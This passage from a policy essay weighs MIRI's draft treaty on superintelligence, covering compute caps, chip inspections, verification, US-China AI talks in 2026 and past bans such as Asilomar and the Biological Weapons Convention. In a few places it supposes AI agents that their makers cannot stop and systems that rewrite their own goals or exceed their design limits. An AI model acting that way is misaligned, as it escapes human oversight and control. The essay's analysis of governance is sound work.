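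The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who may examine the code and data, and smaller runs need no approval. Some models already released used more computation than this limit allows, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and that a low limit leaves a margin in case training methods improve. That is reasonable, but the limit would also block many harmless products. The technical body could make exceptions for products such as medical systems, although an inspector from either country could refuse approval just to hold back the other's companies.

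Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and move it to a site open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any, and a broken chip would count as working until someone destroyed it under supervision.

Enforcement would be weak under a government willing to cheat, because that government would search its own territory. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs like the one in the example. Foreign intelligence services would probably find a large hidden site, but they might miss hundreds of small ones.

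The limits on research are the most contentious part. The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, helps people train across scattered sites or improves AI chips. If the technical body banned a line of research, nobody could fund, publish or teach it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would not be restricted.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but the ageing example shows why they want to restrict it. They estimate that the leading companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to keep track of many of them. But a breakthrough might come from three people with ordinary computers. The exemption for applications also has a gap, because a method that halves the cost of training a medical model may do the same for a general one.

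Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, and nobody could inspect the same country this way more than 20 times a year. But the council must agree unanimously, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would keep its own intelligence service to make up for this. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at military sites, where a rival would most expect to find a secret project.

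If a country defied the ban, treaty members would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had never joined the treaty. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was measured. The threat of attack might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe that an American president would bomb a Chinese data centre over a suspected training run, or that China would keep the promise if one did.

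### How ready are the methods of verification?

Cameras, seals, power meters and resident inspectors are available now, and nuclear inspectors use most of them. Methods for proving what a chip computed are much less mature. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that engineers would need two to five years to build chip controls that could withstand a capable government afraid of getting caught. Weaker versions might take only months. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still thought the best estimate was another two to five years, which would mean late 2027 at the earliest. Software updates could make existing chips report their location sooner, but owners could refuse the updates, and a government could probably defeat them.

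Inspectors could also repeat some of the work that a data centre says it has done and compare the results. Suppose they repeat a random 5% of the declared jobs. If the operator has hidden a banned run behind 100 false declarations, the chance of catching at least one is 99.4% (1 − 0.95^100). With only 10 false declarations, the chance is 40%, so the method is better at catching large violations.

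Repeating a company's computing jobs to check its results also has practical problems. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so an honest result may not match exactly. Companies would have to show inspectors secret code and data. Inspectors can also only check chips they know about, so they would miss work done on a hidden cluster.

Until these methods improve, MIRI's draft would require either inspectors on site all the time or chips that stay switched off. That seems workable for a few hundred large data centres, but not for every office with two dozen chips.

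### Would rivals carry on?

The most common objection to a ban is that other countries would keep building the banned systems. Supporters of a treaty accept much of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The main disagreement is whether the two governments could ever agree and then trust each other.

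That depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose each government values winning the race at 10 points, losing it at −10 and a catastrophe for everyone at −100. If both stop, each scores zero. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether one country races or both do. A government that races while its rival stops can then expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points,

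so it has no reason to cheat. If the rival races, however, stopping scores −28, while racing with an even chance of winning scores −20. Each government would therefore stop if it trusted the other to stop, and race if it didn't. Inspections could solve this problem because they give each side a reason to trust the other.

If the chance of catastrophe is only 5%, racing alone scores 4.5 points, and a side gains by cheating even when its rival has stopped. With these values, that is true whenever the chance is below about 9%. Inspections can then only catch cheats, so a treaty also needs penalties larger than the gain from cheating. The point values are invented, but the example shows why supporters work so hard to persuade leaders that the danger is real.

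Miotti thinks the United States and its allies could begin without a worldwide regulator. They would ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other countries and use their control of the supply of advanced chips to check that nobody else builds it. Wiblin thinks stricter export controls would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and once it does, the United States and its allies will no longer control the supply.

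Developers could also move work abroad, because they don't have to be in the same country as the chips they use. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. Washington can evidently restrict the use of chips abroad, but because of that exemption, the rule would do little to stop an American developer from moving a banned run to Malaysia. A ban would have to bind companies and their staff wherever they work, and the host country would need either a similar law or a good reason to cooperate.

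Having to work in secret would slow developers down. A secret project couldn't openly buy thousands of chips, recruit well-known researchers or sell its product, and any of its staff might report it. MIRI's draft offers informants asylum for themselves and their families. These obstacles would probably stop most companies. Secret state projects would be harder to stop, because a government could fund a project that had no customers and keep its staff on a guarded base.

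### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

In 2023, American and Chinese officials began high-level talks on the dangers of AI, with modest results. When they met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

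Both governments became more concerned in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was good at breaking into computers. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was keeping such models away from groups outside government, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two sides agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said later talks could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control.

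The planned US-China channel for warning of AI incidents is the best evidence that the two countries have a mutual interest. Neither would gain if an AI agent shut down hospitals or started a military crisis and its makers couldn't stop it. But a warning channel is much less than a ban. As the consultant Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

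Progress since then has been unclear. On 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Eight days later, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle it. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

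China publicly favors international rules more than Trump does, but its position doesn't include a halt. In September, a day after warning that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global cooperation, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the United Nations should be the main forum. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that China and the United States discuss rules that would apply worldwide, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, so their reports are better evidence of what Beijing wants others to hear than of what it would accept in negotiations.

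Some influential Chinese experts reject a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such restrictions are close to a rule about controllability, and they might be an easier starting point for talks than a compute cap, which China could see as another attempt to hold it back. But they would be much harder to verify. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same forum that developers themselves may not know in advance when a model will exceed its limits.

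### Surveillance and the concentration of power

How much enforcement intrudes on people's lives depends mostly on how small a site officials have to watch. Inspecting data centres with thousands of chips mainly affects large companies, which are used to auditors. But if the computation needed for the run in the example kept falling threefold a year, then in a little over seven years a single chip could complete the run within 100 days. If it fell sixfold a year, a single chip could do so after about four and a half years. To prevent such runs, officials would then have to monitor private computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

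Their limits on research are meant to avoid that outcome, but they move the surveillance from households to scientists. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers from both countries and elsewhere, governments would track where they worked, and auditors would sit inside some organisations. A government could use the same records to pressure scientists who criticised it. Narrow legal powers, shared control and public reporting would help, as the draft's commentary suggests, but they protect people best in countries with independent courts.

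The draft would also give the United States and China great power over everyone else. A university in India would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train a model with more than 10^22 operations, which 16 chips can perform in about a week. India would at first have no vote on the rules, and might reasonably suspect the two countries of protecting their own lead.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if there is no treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This assumes somebody could control it. If MIRI is right that present methods would produce a superintelligence nobody controls, its makers would have no such power. People who expect its makers to control it have more reason to fear rule by a tiny group, but less reason to fear extinction. Those who are unsure can worry about both, and may think inspections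 are worth accepting to avoid either.

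## How have bans and moratoriums fared in other fields?

Restrictions in other fields have tended to hold when few people could do the forbidden thing and outsiders could see them doing it. In 1974 biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for seven months, apparently without a breach. But the Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons for about 17 years. Frontier AI still has few developers, but it already earns more than most activities that earlier bans stopped.

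### Gene splicing, 1974–75

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Robert Pollack, a teacher on her summer course, insisted that she stop. He feared that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might spread a cancer-causing gene. Mertz dropped the project.

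Other researchers soon used the same kind of technique to make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research.

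A biologist could tell from the plan of an experiment whether it fell into either category. Nobody inspected laboratories, but Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the moratorium. They had helped to organise the response, so they aren't neutral witnesses. Still, their claim is plausible, because a scientist who broke the pause could get credit only by publishing the result, which would have revealed the breach.

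About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 and agreed to let most recombinant DNA research resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on leaving. The scientists still deferred a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

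They also had a new safety method, which was to use bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 that required some experiments to use a strain in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money. It relaxed the rules as evidence of safety built up. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated, and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health after millions of them.

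So scientists can lift a moratorium in steps. Because the danger turned out to be small, though, we can't tell from this case how well the same arrangement would have contained a serious one.

Scientists' restraint also weakened once there was money to be made. Stanford filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Yi reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, then broke the new safety rules while racing to clone the insulin gene.

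### Nuclear tests, 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried an informal moratorium on nuclear tests, starting in late 1958. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 and the next month exploded the largest bomb in history. It must have begun preparing during the moratorium, because a test series takes months to organise.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out most underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. Aircraft thousands of kilometres away could collect radioactive debris from an explosion in the atmosphere. But seismologists at the time couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the site. The Americans wanted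 about seven inspections a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three.

The negotiators therefore banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The three countries kept to the ban, apart from some underground tests that leaked radioactivity across borders. France and China never signed, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did little to hinder the signatories' weapons programmes, since the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand underground tests between them. It is still in force. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has not taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

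A compute threshold resembles the 1963 treaty because it covers the training runs that outsiders are most likely to notice. Moving nuclear tests underground removed most of the fallout, which had alarmed the public, but an AI system trained at a hidden site would be just as dangerous as one trained openly. A ban that covers only visible activity is therefore less useful for AI, unless hiding the training also makes it much slower or smaller.

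### Biological weapons since 1975

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It defines what it bans by purpose. Countries may not develop, make or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

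This definition still applies when someone creates a new microbe, and it doesn't restrict medicine. But the same fermenter can grow anthrax for a vaccine or for a bomb, so an inspector would have to work out what its owner intended. There are no inspectors, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reports that the 189 member countries only exchange voluntary annual declarations.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and violated it from the beginning. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. The Soviet weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it.

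Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Two years later, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. An informant did more than any treaty procedure to expose the largest known breach, which is a reason to protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

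Member countries of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI developers could make the same argument about their code.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so countries can't settle accusations that it has been violated. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of violating the treaty through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no documented evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. An accused country has no agreed way to prove its innocence, which makes it easier for a guilty one to dismiss the charge as propaganda. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological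 Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures must cover the full range of threats, including threats to agriculture and those made possible by AI.

### Risky virus research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics feared the altered virus would escape and start a pandemic.

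After several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some of this work in October 2014. The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals. It stopped 21 projects at first, but the NIH later exempted ten. Privately funded work could continue. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

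The main difficulty was defining which research to pause, because nobody knows for certain what a modified virus will do until someone tests it. In 2016 NIH officials decided that the pause did not cover a project by EcoHealth Alliance, a research group that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan. They told the group to stop and report if any of its modified coronaviruses grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said the group had failed to report promptly that a modified virus had made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. Scientists and politicians still argue over whether the project was gain-of-function research.

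The AI capability limits that OpenAI's leaders have suggested would be a similar tripwire. The EcoHealth dispute is a good reason for someone other than the developer to see the measurements.

The dispute has since widened. The Trump administration stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the ban can apply to any biological agent, not only those on a list. It covers work that poses a substantial risk of certain outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and that could significantly harm society. Borderline projects may still get funding after an independent review.

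虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The choice of tuberculosis supports the critics, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, by contrast, Wain-Hobson welcomes the case-by-case review of grey areas because no list can cover everything researchers might do.

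Broad wording covers dangers that a list would miss, but it leaves scientists unable to tell in advance whether the government may fund their work. The AI bill's warning signs raise the same problem.

The policy's ban on funding for mirror life avoids this problem. Mirror life means microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Nobody has made such a microbe, and some scientists think a ban is premature, but a chemist could recognise such a project by its ingredients. A ban can therefore cover something that doesn't exist yet if it has a distinctive physical feature, but nobody has found such a feature for superintelligence.

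### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that it is illegal in 70 countries. Many countries allow laboratory research on embryos, usually for up to 14 days, so the prohibited step is starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and everyone involved knows when they are taking it.

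In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried weak penalties, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made this kind of gene editing a specific crime.

Several foreign scientists knew of He's plans but didn't alert the authorities, so the informal supervision that had worked in 1974 failed in this case. A small team with ordinary fertility equipment could do the work without attracting attention. The punishment came only after the birth, when the edits could not be undone. Even so, the ban has largely held. He was imprisoned, and nobody else has publicly claimed such a birth since.

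Restrictions on heritable gene editing burden families with inherited diseases, though most can instead have doctors test several embryos and implant one without the harmful mutation. This doesn't work for a few couples, such as those in which both partners have the same recessive disease, because all their embryos would inherit it.

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups that considered using embryo editing in pregnancies despite the ban. One has closed, and its co-founder Cathy Tie went on to launch Origin Genomics, which tests gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. She told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that it may be time to reconsider the ban. Hunt reports that scientists can now edit embryos much more precisely, though serious obstacles remain.

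If heritable editing becomes safe, governments will have to decide how much safety is enough. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that many scientists would not even consider it without "absolute assurance of complete safety". No medical treatment meets that standard, so a ban that could be lifted only on that condition would be permanent in practice.

### Which of these resembles AI?

| Activity | Who could do it | Could outsiders see it? | Money at stake | Could people recognise it before harm? |
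|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | A small group of specialised laboratories | Mainly through publications | Small then, large within a few years | Yes, from the plan |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Four countries | Yes, if above ground | None directly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Many governments | Rarely | None for weapons, much for the same equipment | Only if they knew the purpose |
| Risky virus research, 2014 | A small group of specialised laboratories | Partly, through grant applications | Little | Often disputed |
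| Gene-edited babies | Many skilled teams | Usually only after a birth | Little so far | Yes |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | About a dozen developers or somewhat more | Large training runs, but little else | Tens of billions of dollars a year | By size, but not reliably by danger |

Training frontier AI resembles nuclear testing in that few organisations can do it and the largest sites are visible, but this may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they agree that they should. It cites the growing number of AI chips in smaller countries and published research on training models across scattered sites. If those trends continue, enforcing a ban on AI training could become more like policing biological weapons.

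The American government also has less influence over AI developers than it had over biologists. In 1976 and 2014, it could control research by withholding grants, without passing a law. Frontier AI companies get their funding from investors and customers, so a similar halt would need legislation or the companies' consent.

A conference like Asilomar would be harder to arrange for AI because companies now build nearly all frontier models. The researchers who called for a pause in 1974 worked at universities and public institutes, and few of them had a product to sell. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes a 2008 essay in which Berg doubted that such a conference could reach consensus among more contentious views. He also wrote there that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this approach.

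### Do governments give up technologies more often than people think?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people do sometimes hold back technologies. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, and treaties ended American attempts to use the weather as a weapon. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, avoided or abandoned a technology.

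He thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built, and because they tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Both biases are plausible, and the nuclear programmes are good evidence that governments sometimes give up things of great military value.

But many of his cases involve little deliberate restraint. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, although petrol cars could also travel much farther. Many governments that dropped nuclear programmes could rely on an ally's weapons. A list of 160 cases also doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the technologies that people tried and failed to restrain.

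A common reply is that none of these technologies had commercial value comparable to AI's. Maas concedes part of this, saying that restraint was easier when a technology took years to build and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or missing in AI. The gene-splicing pause was the shortest of the five restrictions described above, and it stopped the work with the best commercial prospects.

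Commercial value doesn't always prevent a ban. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, were a large business in 1987, when governments agreed to cut production because the gases destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support a phase-out, partly because it could sell substitutes.

AI companies have less reason to fight a ban on superintelligence alone than a freeze on current models, because nobody sells superintelligence yet. But they would probably fight both, since their investors are counting on much more capable systems.

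Rivalry between governments adds a difficulty that DuPont didn't face. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. One lesson is that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to a compute cap.

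The review also suggests that new technologies can briefly make ambitious agreements possible, though most proposals still fail. The test ban treaty came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides, and it succeeded partly because diplomats had already spent years working on drafts.
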